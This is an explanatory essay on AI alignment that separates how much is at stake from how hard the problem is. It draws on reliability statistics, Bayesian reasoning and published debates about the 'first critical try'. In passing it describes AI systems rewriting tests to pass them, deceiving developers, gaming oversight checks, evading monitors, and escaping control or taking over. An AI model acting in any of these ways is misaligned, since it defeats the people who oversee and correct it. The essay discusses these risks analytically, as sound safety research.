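# Importance and difficulty in arguments about how hard AI alignment will be

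## Two questions: how much is at stake and how hard the problem is

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. It is needed because companies train modern AI systems, such as large language models, instead of programming their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs score well on examples, human ratings or automatic tests. The trained system does whatever earned high scores, which can differ from what the developers wanted. For example, a coding model scored on passing tests may learn to rewrite the tests, which researchers call reward hacking.

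People can often catch such behaviour today by checking the output. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, gives the usual reason to doubt that this will last, which is that present methods rely on human supervision, and people cannot reliably supervise a system more capable than they are. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) The worry is greatest for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A superintelligence with the wrong aims might take control away from humanity or kill everyone.

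Disputes about AI alignment mix questions about how important the problem is and how difficult it is. Its importance, also called the stakes, is how much people lose if nobody solves it or gain if somebody does. Its difficulty is how much work, time or new insight it takes to reach a stated standard of success, meaning the failure rate or outcome that counts as solving it.

Anyone who claims that alignment is hard has to state their standard for success, because people set it at very different levels. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, would accept a powerful AI that carries out one decisive feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Aviation regulators require a far lower risk of disaster before they certify an aircraft. Claiming that alignment is hard even by Yudkowsky's standard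 is therefore much stronger than claiming it is hard by a regulator's.

How much is at stake in a problem is a separate question from how hard it is to solve. Severe cholera can kill within hours, yet a drink of clean water, sugar and salt saves most patients who get it in time. AIDS has killed tens of millions of people, and four decades of research, starting in the 1980s, failed to produce a vaccine. Fermat's last theorem went unproved for more than 350 years, but hardly anyone outside mathematics would have noticed if it had never been proved.

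Cholera also shows that a problem can become easier while the stakes stay the same. Before doctors developed a rehydration drink in the 1960s, cholera was much harder to treat because patients needed sterile fluid through a drip, but it was just as deadly if untreated.

### What writers mean by "hard"

Difficulty is the messier notion. Writers who call alignment hard mean at least five different things by it.

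The simplest sense in which a problem can be hard is that it takes a lot of total effort, which people usually count in person-years (one person working full time for a year). Bringing electricity to every village in a large country is hard in this sense, although engineers know each step before they start.

In a pinned Twitter post, Yudkowsky called the safe alignment of a powerful AI "difficult" if it takes at least two years longer, or 50% more serial time, whichever is less, than building a powerful AI without trying to align it. Serial time is time spent on steps that have to follow one another, so hiring more people does not shorten it. The threshold is six months for a project that would otherwise take one year, and two years for any project that would otherwise take four years or more.

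Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, compares two projects that have the same ideas and similar computing power. In one, a responsible team hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25%. In the other, the team takes every shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky expects the responsible team to be slower because it writes extra code, runs extra tests and cannot always take the fastest route. For instance, if people must approve each of the system's major actions, the work can go no faster than they can approve them.

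This threshold is modest, since many ordinary software projects overrun by half. Yudkowsky grants that alignment could be easy in theory and still take that much longer in practice. The delay matters because teams are competing, and if a careless one finishes first, the world gets its AI. So a person can agree that alignment is difficult in Yudkowsky's sense and also believe that a world willing to wait two years would solve it.

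The alignment tax is a broader measure. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines it as the extra money, developer time or computing power needed to ensure that a system is aligned, along with any performance lost, compared with an unaligned alternative. The tax ranges from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, to a maximum where aligning the system removes all of its performance. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea.

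*Alignment tax*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes two ways Christiano saw of dealing with the tax. Developers can accept it, because someone persuades them or because they agree to do so together, or researchers can reduce it, by advancing the algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing ones easier to align. Only the second route depends purely on the technical problem. Whether developers will accept the tax depends on what they think is at stake and on what their rivals do, so a tax that is routine in one industry can be ruinous in another.

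Extra time is one part of the tax, and the two measures can give different results. A laboratory that spends 40% more on computing power to align a model, without finishing any later, has paid a substantial tax, even though the work was not at all difficult by Yudkowsky's test.

Other writers call alignment hard because they think it needs a new paradigm, a basic approach different from training ever larger neural networks. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* replies to a podcast interview in which, on the reply's reading, Yudkowsky argued that alignment is impossible within the current paradigm. The reply mainly argues that human values form by a fairly simple process, on principles not very different from those behind present-day deep learning, so researchers might guide a similar process in an AI. It does not propose a new paradigm.

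*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that if future systems are largely scaled-up versions of current ones, researchers can develop and test safety methods on the models they already have. By the same reasoning, a method that shows no sign of working on current models will probably not work later either, which counts against waiting for a breakthrough that would help only with future systems. This argument depends on future systems resembling current ones. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* takes a quite positive view of how well aligned current models are but expresses serious worry about their successors, which makes sense only if later systems will pose problems that current ones do not.

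Finally, "hard" can mean that people will probably fail, given the effort they are likely to make. This depends on the problem and also on budgets, deadlines and the chance to correct mistakes. That chance may run out at what some writers call the first critical try, the first use of an AI able to cause irreversible catastrophe. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is pessimistic only in this sense. It describes alignment as a solvable machine-learning problem, then compares about 300 full-time technical safety researchers with perhaps 100,000 or more people working on AI in total. Those are rough counts from 2023, but the form of the argument does not depend on them. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* goes further and allows for failure even if the problem is at the easy end of a scale of difficulty. The scale runs from trivial to impossible, with the steam engine near the bottom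 and P versus NP, a notoriously hard question in computer science, near the top. At the easy end, developers would only have to train away misbehaviour that they can easily detect, and the essay adds that failing there would be particularly embarrassing.

### Easy to use, hard to find

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives readers who know machine learning an example that shows how far these meanings can diverge. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result on. For decades, most researchers used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. During training, a correction signal travels backwards through the layers and is multiplied at each one by the curve's slope, which is never more than 0.25. After ten layers, at most about a millionth of the signal remains unless something else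 in the network boosts it, so the early layers barely learn.

The remedy was a function called ReLU, which returns the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 for every positive input, so the signal passes through without shrinking. Switching to ReLU takes one line of code and reduces the computation needed to run the network. The problem was therefore very easy as measured by total effort, extra time or tax, and it needed no new paradigm. Yet the field took decades to find and adopt the answer. A project in 1990 that needed it within five years would very probably have failed.

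Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible in principle, or that people couldn't achieve it with a hundred years and the chance to retry after each failure. He fears that dangerous systems will arrive while the world is still at the "sigmoid stage", before it has found the simple insights that would make alignment work reliably. One reader replied that such insights come largely by luck, some after decades and some within minutes, so there is a fair chance of finding the right ones in time.

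If the reader is right, adding researchers helps a good deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person-year has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the missing idea. Then n person-years succeed with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 26% for 300 person-years and 95% for 3,000. A problem's tractability is how much one more unit of work raises the chance of success. Here it starts at 0.1 percentage points per person-year and falls to about 0.005 after 3,000 person-years. So a problem can be difficult, taking 1,000 person-years to solve on average, and each early person-year can still be worthwhile. But if the idea depends on another discovery that nobody has made yet, the first thousand person-years may achieve nothing.

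### Risk combines probability and loss

Risk, in its technical sense, is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by the size of the loss. In everyday speech, "a 5% risk" usually means the probability alone. The two can differ widely, since stubbing a toe is common but hardly matters. After a fatal helicopter crash, worried relatives begged the physician Peter Attia never to fly in a helicopter again. In *Making sense of tragedy*, Attia admits that emotion led him to conflate how often an accident happens with how bad it is when it does.

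A 1% chance of losing a million lives and a 50% chance of losing 20,000 both give 10,000 expected deaths, so we can't tell from that figure alone whether the disaster is likely. Even if we know the probability, we still don't know how hard the problem is to solve. A dam could have the same 10% chance of bursting whether no engineer knows how to repair it or the owner refuses to pay for a week's work.

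The two towns need different remedies, and the right response to AI likewise depends on how hard alignment is. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* discusses the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. It says that if alignment is very hard, humanity must shut down the development of advanced AI or will probably die, and that if alignment is less hard, most of the effort should go into alignment itself. Failure would be equally bad in either case, so agreeing about the stakes doesn't settle which response is right. Experts on both sides are confident, which suggests that the field does not yet understand the core issues well. The essay's compromise is to work hard on alignment and also slow down AI development.

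A late 2024 exchange on LessWrong (collected under *All of O O's Comments + Replies*) shows how easily people can mistake alarm about AI for a judgment that alignment is hard. A user named O O asked why almost every post there assumed that alignment is impossible and that survival requires a 100-year international ban. This did not seem particularly honest to O O, since alignment might turn out to be quite tractable. Seth Herd replied that many people do think alignment is very hard, but that the more common assumption is only that it is not trivial, because the range of opinion shows that nobody yet knows how hard it is.

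Another commenter challenged the inference itself. A 5% chance that your plane will crash is reason enough for extreme concern, and for doing anything in your power to stay off it. With 200 people on board, that is ten expected deaths. But you wouldn't conclude from that risk that safe flight is impossible.

Someone objected that if AI also has, say, a 50% chance of making the coming decades chaotic, people should mostly work on the 50%. That may be good advice about priorities, but it doesn't refute the point about the plane. As the reply noted, people's concern doesn't show that they believe alignment is impossible. O O may still have been right about some of the forum's members, but the evidence would have to come from what they wrote about difficulty rather than from their alarm.

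A further comment helps explain why such a forum can sound gloomier than its members are. The policies people choose now matter much more if alignment turns out to be hard, because if it turns out to be easy, things go fine by default, at least as far as alignment is concerned. Someone who thinks the hard case is unlikely can therefore have good reason to spend most of their time writing about it.

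People can also mistake a low estimate of the difficulty for a low estimate of the stakes. One LessWrong commenter sensed social pressure on the site against suggesting that alignment might be relatively easy, as though anyone who thought so could not be taking the subject seriously, but acknowledged that this might be a misreading.

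## When one question does bear on the other

People can sometimes reasonably infer a problem's difficulty from its importance, or its importance from its difficulty. The stakes affect how reliable a solution has to be and how many people look for one. The difficulty affects whether another year of work is worth doing. Each inference is only as good as the connection it relies on, such as a safety standard or a research budget.

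### Higher stakes demand more testing

The more harm a failure does, the less often people will tolerate it. Suppose a regulator accepts one expected death per million uses of a machine. The machine may then fail once in a million uses if each failure kills one person, but only once in 100 million if each failure kills 100.

Engineers faced very strict reliability requirements when they began to trust software with aircraft and trains. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, list some of them. The most familiar was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation in a civil airliner, and a processor for urban trains had to fail less than once in a trillion hours. If one critical system only just met the airliner requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure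 over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

A short calculation shows how much testing such figures require. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit for p with 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n trials without a failure would have had less than a 5% chance.

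So a tester who can tolerate one failure in 100 trials needs about 300 trials without a failure, and one who can tolerate one in a million needs 3 million. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the second tester needs 4.7 million trials instead of 3 million. To meet the airliner standard, a tester needs 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli at NASA did a similar calculation for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester should expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, although costs rarely allow more than ten. The one exception they found is a system that runs slowly in use but can be tested quickly.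 If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 1.32 years. A flight controller already handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is a little more hopeful, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

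A good track record can't replace the missing tests either. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on all n of its past projects. Someone who began with no opinion about the method should put the probability that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones.

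All of this concerns the difficulty of demonstrating safety, which is a separate task from building a safe system. People sometimes build a safe system without being able to prove beforehand that it is safe. Littlewood and Strigini note that telephone switches in the American Bell system reportedly kept to their limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence came from many copies in daily use. Higher stakes make it more important to know a program's failure rate, but they don't change the rate. A program that fails once in ten million runs will do so whether it controls a toy or a reactor.

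A stricter standard can also make a system harder to build, if the system does not yet meet the standard. In one set of test data for a command and control system, increasing the average time between failures 3.6-fold took nearly 12 times as much total running time. Programmers find and fix the frequent faults first, so the ones that remain are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A team whose system already meets the standard has none of this work left, but no one can tell from the stakes whether a system meets it.

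The stakes alone don't determine how strict a safety standard should be, either. Military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the simple, conservative design that is least likely to break down may be the most likely to lose to an enemy. A surgical robot need only improve on human surgeons, who make mistakes fairly often. Yudkowsky's standard for a powerful AI allows almost a 50% chance of disaster, which is very lax given the stakes. Five trials without a disaster would be enough to show with 95% confidence that a system met it, if the risk of a failed trial were acceptable.

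The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful for advanced AI. The Future of Humanity Institute's *AI Governance*, a 2018 research agenda by Allan Dafoe, warns that an intelligent system may be able to model the people overseeing it and game their checks. Three million clean tests would then show only that the system behaves well in tests. This is a reason to expect alignment to be difficult, but it comes from the system's abilities and would apply equally if less were at stake.

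### Problems that have resisted effort

A problem that has defeated a lot of capable people is probably hard. How confident we should be depends on how much they tried.

Suppose a problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that after a large effort 10% of easy problems remain unsolved, compared with 90% of hard ones. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an unsolved problem is hard:

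(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

Now suppose that hardly anyone has tried, so that 80% of easy problems and 98% of hard ones remain unsolved. The same calculation gives 0.98/(0.98 + 0.80), or 55%, barely more than the 50% we started with.

Importance does not appear in either calculation and matters only through the effort it attracted. The long failure to find an AIDS vaccine is good evidence that one is hard to make, and the number of deaths is relevant only because it helps explain why so many researchers tried. The failed attempts to prove Fermat's last theorem were also good evidence that a proof was hard to find, even though almost nothing depended on finding one.

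People often can't guess a problem's difficulty to within a factor of ten. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who studied how to prioritize such problems at the Future of Humanity Institute, treats difficulty as a threshold. A problem is fully solved once a certain amount of work has gone into it, and any less work achieves nothing. Someone very unsure where the threshold lies can give each order of magnitude the same probability, so that 100 to 1,000 person-years is as likely as 1,000 to 10,000.

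Suppose the problem could plausibly take anywhere from 100 to 1 million person-years to solve, and at the start is as likely to take more than 10,000 as less. If 1,000 person-years pass without success, totals below 1,000 are ruled out and the median rises to about 32,000. After 10,000 person-years without success, the median reaches 100,000. Each tenfold increase in failed effort roughly triples the median.

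Cotton-Barratt says this update holds only if we would have recognized success. We usually would with a proof or a vaccine, but it is less clear that we would with alignment, because nobody can test a method on a superintelligence before one exists. Researchers may already have found part of the answer without being able to tell, in which case the lack of an agreed solution is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks.

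The amount of work already done also matters. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a 2022 post, roughly estimated that 20 researchers had worked on technical alignment for 20 hours a week over five years, or 100,000 hours, without reaching consensus on a solution. The commenter thought the field had since grown much larger. The estimate comes to only about 50 person-years, and the 300 or so researchers in the 2023 count would have done six times as much in one year. A failure to solve alignment in 50 person-years should only slightly change an open-minded observer's view of how hard it is.

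If nobody has worked on a problem, people may have overlooked it, or they may have looked at it and seen no way to make progress. The post quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who recalled that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to approach them, even though success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* attributes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health to ageing in some way, yet only a few institutes study how to prevent its physical causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is too hard.

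Neglect of a problem can be evidence that it is difficult, but only if the people who chose not to work on it examined it carefully first. Anyone who cites the small number of alignment researchers as evidence that alignment is or isn't hard needs to know why others chose different work.

### Where extra work does the most good

Difficulty also bears on importance in practice, because the value of another year of work depends partly on how hard the problem is. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* illustrates this with an imaginary conversation about a company whose drones will buy and sell goods in poor countries. Amber, an investor, fears that the careless man in charge will leave the drones open to theft. She argues that even raising the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral, a security expert, answers that good advice multiplies the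 odds instead of adding percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, advice that improves them fivefold makes them 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success still rounds to zero.

The same fivefold improvement does far more for a project with a reasonable chance to begin with:

| Chance of success before | Chance after odds improve fivefold | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
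| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 46.9% | 31.9 |
| 50% | 83.3% | 33.3 |
| 90% | 97.8% | 7.8 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 |

These figures lie on a logistic curve, an S-shape that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If E is the total effort, M the effort that gives an even chance, and k a number for how steep the curve is, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(E − M)))

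The slope of this curve, kP(1 − P), is how much one more unit of effort adds to the chance of success. It is greatest when P is 50%, and only about a twenty-fifth as large at 1% or 99%. An easy problem is near the top of the curve, because the effort people would make anyway will probably solve it, and a nearly impossible one is near the bottom. An extra researcher has the best chance of making a difference on a problem between these extremes.

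The value of that extra unit is the slope times V, the value of a solution. Raising V makes all work on the problem more valuable without moving the peak. On curves of equal steepness, effort on a problem with a 1% chance of success is worth as much as effort on one with a 50% chance if about 25 times as much is at stake. So it can make sense to work on a nearly hopeless problem when the stakes are enormous, and choosing to do so doesn't imply that the problem is any less hopeless.

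How sharply safety improves with added inputs makes a large difference, separately from the total cost of safety. Dafoe's agenda asks about the "safety production function" of advanced AI, which is how inputs such as money, talent, computing power and evaluation time turn into safety. It distinguishes an easy case, where preventing catastrophe costs perhaps 1–10% as much as developing the system, from a medium case at 10–100% and a hard case above that. In the medium case the function might also be steep, so that the problem would be manageable with two years to work on a finished system but almost impossible without them.

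Two projects could each have an even chance of making their system safe after 12 months of work, yet benefit very differently from an extra month. If the chance follows a steep logistic curve, it might be 0.25% after 6 months and 99.75% after 18. On a gentle curve, it might be 27% and 73%. A thirteenth month would then add 23 percentage points on the steep curve and 4 on the gentle one, while a seventh month would add less than half a point on the steep curve and more than 3 on the gentle one. An estimate of how many months the work takes would not show this difference, which matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to argue for a short delay.

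Charities and career advisers use a related tool, the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, to compare problems as different as malaria and nuclear war. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* traces it to Holden Karnofsky's work for the charity evaluator GiveWell around 2013. In the quantitative version, the value of an extra dollar is the product of three ratios:

- Importance is the good done per percentage of the problem solved.
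- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar.

Suppose solving a problem would be worth $1 billion, people already spend $10 million a year on it, and each 1% increase in spending would solve 0.01% of it. Another $1 million is a 10% increase, so it would solve 0.1% of the problem and do $1 million of good. If a solution were worth twice as much, that money would do twice as much good, but it would still solve 0.1% of the problem.

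Cotton-Barratt derived nearly the same three factors from the threshold model. The value of an extra dollar is kB/z, where B is the annual benefit of a solution, z is the spending so far, and k measures tractability (this is not the k of the logistic curve). For a problem that might be solvable soon, k is roughly p/ln(y/z), where p is the chance that total spending of y would bring success. Because of the logarithm, even a large error about difficulty changes the value much less. Suppose someone estimates even odds of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold, but it would actually have to grow ten-thousandfold to reach those odds. Correcting the estimate only halves the value of the next dollar. Difficulty reduces the value to almost nothing only when p itself is close to zero, as for a perpetual motion machine.

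The 2022 post on tractability extends this argument, taking as its baseline a problem with a 10% chance of being solved if resources double. If a problem were ten times less tractable, even 1,000 times the resources would give only about a 10% chance, and the post suggests that few solvable problems are that hard, offering a Mars colony as an example. A problem ten times more tractable would almost certainly be solved by one doubling. Most problems that people seriously consider should therefore lie within a hundredfold range of tractability, while their importance can vary far more. The argument assumes that each doubling of resources solves a similar share of the problem, and it excludes problems that are impossible or that nobody knows how to attack. Part of the disagreement about alignment is whether it is one of those exceptions.

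This rule of thumb is easy to misuse. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a 2025 essay on back-of-the-envelope estimates, gives the example of a plan to vaccinate 100 people. Someone then expands the definition of the problem to include 100,000 people in a war zone. The problem's importance rises about a thousandfold, but the rule of thumb limits the loss of tractability to a hundredfold, so the plan looks ten times better even though the next dollar would still go to the same 100 people. An alignment advocate makes the same error by counting humanity's whole future as the benefit while assuming that securing it takes only modestly more work.

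Ignoring uncertainty about difficulty can also lead people to overestimate what extra effort will achieve. In Cotton-Barratt's model, doubling the effort on a problem adds 30 percentage points to the chance of success if the threshold for success could lie anywhere within a factor of ten, but only 7.5 points if the range spans a factor of 10,000. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* applies this to AI alignment, which people often describe as all-or-nothing. Someone who guesses that the field is just short of what it needs may conclude that a little more effort will decide whether it succeeds. Given how little anyone knows about the true threshold, the extra effort is far more likely to make no difference, though a small chance of making one may still justify it.

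The essay also shows why importance and tractability can't always be estimated separately and multiplied. In its example, a coin toss decides which of two puzzles goes into a box. One is worth $1,000 and has less than a 0.1% chance of being solved in an hour, while the other is worth $1 and is trivial. An hour's work on the box is worth a dollar at most, because the $1,000 puzzle will almost never be solved. Multiplying the average prize (about $500) by the average chance of success (about 50%) gives $250 instead. Estimates about AI could be wrong in the same way if the futures with the most at stake are also the ones in which alignment is hardest.

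### When stakes attract effort

Higher stakes can make success harder to demonstrate, but they can also make success more likely by drawing in money and people. A commenter on the tractability post gives the example of COVID-19 vaccines. Increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would have had no appreciable chance of solving the problem, since neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people. But it was obvious from the start that far more money would come.

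Cotton-Barratt's model gives a rough idea of how strong this effect could be. A lone funder chooses between spending a dollar on research this year and keeping it for a year at interest rate i. Research is the better choice until total spending reaches kB/i, where B is the annual benefit of a solution. With i at 3% and k at 1/15, that limit is about twice B, and a tenfold larger benefit justifies ten times the spending. For the problem that might take between 100 and 1 million person-years, raising total effort from 1,000 to 10,000 person-years would raise the chance of success, as judged at the outset, from 25% to 50%, without changing how much work the problem requires.

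The same tenfold rise in stakes could use up the extra money. To keep the expected loss the same, people must cut the tolerable failure rate tenfold, and by the rule of three that takes ten times as many trials without a failure. A tenfold budget would pay for those trials but might leave little for anything else. Whether higher stakes make a problem easier or harder overall therefore depends on the problem.

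Higher stakes don't reliably lead to more effort, either. Most of the benefits may go to people who can't pay, such as future generations, whose interests 80,000 Hours thinks society greatly undervalues. Cotton-Barratt allows that one funder's support may attract others or persuade them that they are no longer needed. High stakes can also draw people into the wrong kind of work. The man who runs the drone company does worry, but about a rival reaching the market first. In his agenda, Dafoe considers it possible that even a small lead in AI brings large political or economic rewards. If so, more money will go into building powerful systems quickly, and developers will be less willing to slow down for safety.

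### Changing only the stakes

One way to test whether an estimate of difficulty depends on how much is at stake is to imagine different stakes and see whether the estimate changes. Everything else must stay fixed, including the AI system, the standard of success, the people and money available, and the chance to correct mistakes. Evidence about difficulty that would be the same after the change is independent of the stakes.

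Coral makes much the same point when Amber protests that insecure drones would be a disaster. Coral replies that robust systems take longer to build than fragile ones, even when the delay would be terrible. The usual doubt about supervising superintelligence also passes the test, since it applies whether the system is running a power grid or writing crossword puzzles. The argument that alignment must be hard because a mistake could kill everyone fails the test, because without the deaths it gives no reason to expect difficulty.

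An estimate of difficulty that changes with the stakes can still be right. The person making it may have assumed, without saying so, that higher stakes would bring a stricter standard or a bigger budget. Both assumptions can be reasonable, and other people can check them once they are stated.

Changing only the stakes is tricky. A more capable AI could do more damage and would also be harder to supervise, so comparing a chess program with a superintelligence changes both the stakes and the difficulty. A better comparison keeps the AI the same and adds a hypothetical second human civilization beyond its reach. Extinction on Earth would then be a much smaller loss, because humanity would go on, but training on Earth would produce the same systems with the same aims, and engineers would need the same insights to align them.

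If the second civilization in this example could watch Earth fail and learn from it, humanity would get another attempt, which would make the problem easier regardless of the stakes. Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try depends on there being no second attempt.

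## Published arguments that move between stakes and difficulty

### One chance to get it right

The argument from the first critical try is probably the best-known reason for thinking that alignment is hard, and it begins with what happens if alignment fails. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky spreads it over several entries in a long list. Put in order, the steps are:

1. A capable enough AI with the wrong aims would kill everyone. (stakes)
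2. Developers therefore can't learn from a failure at that level and try again. (follows from the stakes)
3. For the same reason, they have to train and test their methods on weaker systems. (follows from the stakes)
4. Alignment that works on weaker systems will probably not carry over to dangerous ones. (difficulty)
5. The first attempt that matters will therefore probably fail. (conclusion about difficulty)

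Yudkowsky soundly argues that if failure kills everyone, there is no second try, and losing the chance to correct mistakes makes almost any problem harder. The added difficulty comes from losing that chance, whatever the number of deaths. People easily remember the argument as "alignment is hard because we would all die", which would be a mistake. If an unaligned AI killed only the fifty people on its project and erased everything they had learned, nearly everyone would survive, but the next team would start from nothing and face the same problem with the same single try.

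Yudkowsky's view that people could succeed with a hundred years and unlimited retries also depends on the number of tries. He would hold it even if each failure destroyed all the galaxies, as long as people could then go back four years and start again.

How much it matters to have only one attempt depends on how likely each attempt is to fail. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, ten attempts give an 89% chance that at least one succeeds, so having only one lowers the chance of success from 89% to 20%. If each attempt has a 99.9% chance, having only one hardly matters. Having only one attempt magnifies the difficulty a problem already has, but it can't by itself make an easy problem hard.

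The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) that having only one chance to get something right doesn't by itself make failure likely. Anyone who opens a bottle of water and takes a sip is making a first critical try at not being poisoned, and would not live to learn from a failure, but nobody worries because the water is almost certainly fine. Similarly, a small experiment near a supervolcano might in principle set off an eruption that wipes out humanity, but the lack of a second chance needn't worry anyone if the evidence makes that extremely unlikely. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time. Engineers landed astronauts on the moon after learning enough from similar work in which mistakes did less harm. Carlsmith takes the core of the worry about AI to be that developers can't learn enough in this way, and he treats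 that as a separate claim from the lack of a second chance.

Yudkowsky does defend that claim on technical grounds. A more intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacks, so some problems may appear only once a system is intelligent enough to be dangerous, or may return then after developers thought they had fixed them. Developers also can't practice some of the tasks that matter. Yudkowsky's usual example of an act big enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. Nobody could make a thousand failed attempts at that, because people would notice.

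Yudkowsky also makes a rough calculation about deception. If the problems of aligning a superintelligence appear one after another as systems improve, and deceiving the developers comes about halfway through the sequence, then around half of the problems would first appear in systems that may already be hiding things. He presents the halfway point as a guess made in ignorance, and the calculation gives every problem equal weight, however easy it is to fix.

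None of these technical reasons is about how many people would die, and most would apply just as well to an AI that could outwit only the directors of one company. So the argument doesn't infer difficulty from the stakes, though it sounds as if it does. Anyone who rejects it has to answer the claim that alignment won't carry over.

Carlsmith also asks whether a first critical try has to come. In the usual story, one AI becomes able to take over the world by itself. People might prevent that by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system. Ruling out a group of AIs that could take over together is harder, since people will probably rely on some AIs to monitor others. AIs might also disempower humanity without cooperating, if enough of them escaped human control at about the same time. If two escapes happen six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before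 the second begins, but they have much less time if the gap is a few days. Extinction would be equally bad in every case, so the stakes don't indicate how many chances people will have.

### The gap between Before and After

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, rebuilt the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The founders of the AI company Mechanize, whom *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* quotes, found it hard to answer because it reads more like an extended metaphor than an argument and doesn't lay out its premises cleanly. Part of the book's online supplement, which appears in the comments on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is easier to pin down:

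1. At some point AI becomes able to kill everyone if it tries. (stakes)
2. Developers can test their methods safely only before that point. (follows from the stakes)
3. An AI that really can take over has an option that weaker systems lacked, and it may behave differently as a result. (difficulty)
4. Nobody has a theory of AI minds that is good enough to predict the change. (difficulty)
5. Methods that passed every test beforehand will therefore probably fail. (conclusion about difficulty)

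Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the third step with a co-worker named Bob. Suppose you are thinking of making Bob dictator of your country, so you first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. You learn little from the trial, because as mock dictator Bob can't send the army to intimidate parliament, and the townspeople can still beat him up.

An AI's power to take over raises both the stakes and the difficulty of alignment, because it makes a failure catastrophic and makes tests on weaker systems less informative. That is a good reason to expect the highest stakes and the hardest problems to occur together. But someone who already knows how capable an AI is learns nothing more about the difficulty from hearing how many people it could kill.

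One commenter agreed that an AI that can take over is in a different situation but doubted that the difference must matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The commenter thought an argument this abstract can't show that alignment is one of the cases where a change of situation causes failure.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied that there would be many Bobs. Companies already use AI systems as coding assistants on short tasks. Later generations will do the work of an intern, then of a junior employee, then of a manager in charge of other Bobs, and perhaps one will be mayor of a real town. Barak thinks it highly unlikely that every generation would hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, as the book's story requires. If things go badly, he expects that people will have had many chances to get it right and missed them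 all.

Others in the thread objected that developers may catch a scheming model, improve their monitoring and retrain, but the improved monitoring gets its final test only when an AI can really take over, and nobody can repeat that test. One commenter compared this to a football team that has trained well but never played a match. Barak answered that there is no single match day, because models are already in use and each generation does a little more than the last.

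Asked whether AI would ever be able to take over, Barak agreed that once AI systems run much of the world's infrastructure, they could cause an extinction-level event if they all turned malicious at once. So the two sides roughly agree about the stakes but disagree about difficulty, specifically about whether people will learn enough from the failures they see along the way. Evidence can bear on that question. A gradual, visible rise in covert misbehaviour from one generation of models to the next would support Barak's view. Another commenter would become more hopeful if current models had failure rates near zero on the safety tests their developers already run, though someone else warned that researchers who aim for zero may mistake a falling rate for real progress.

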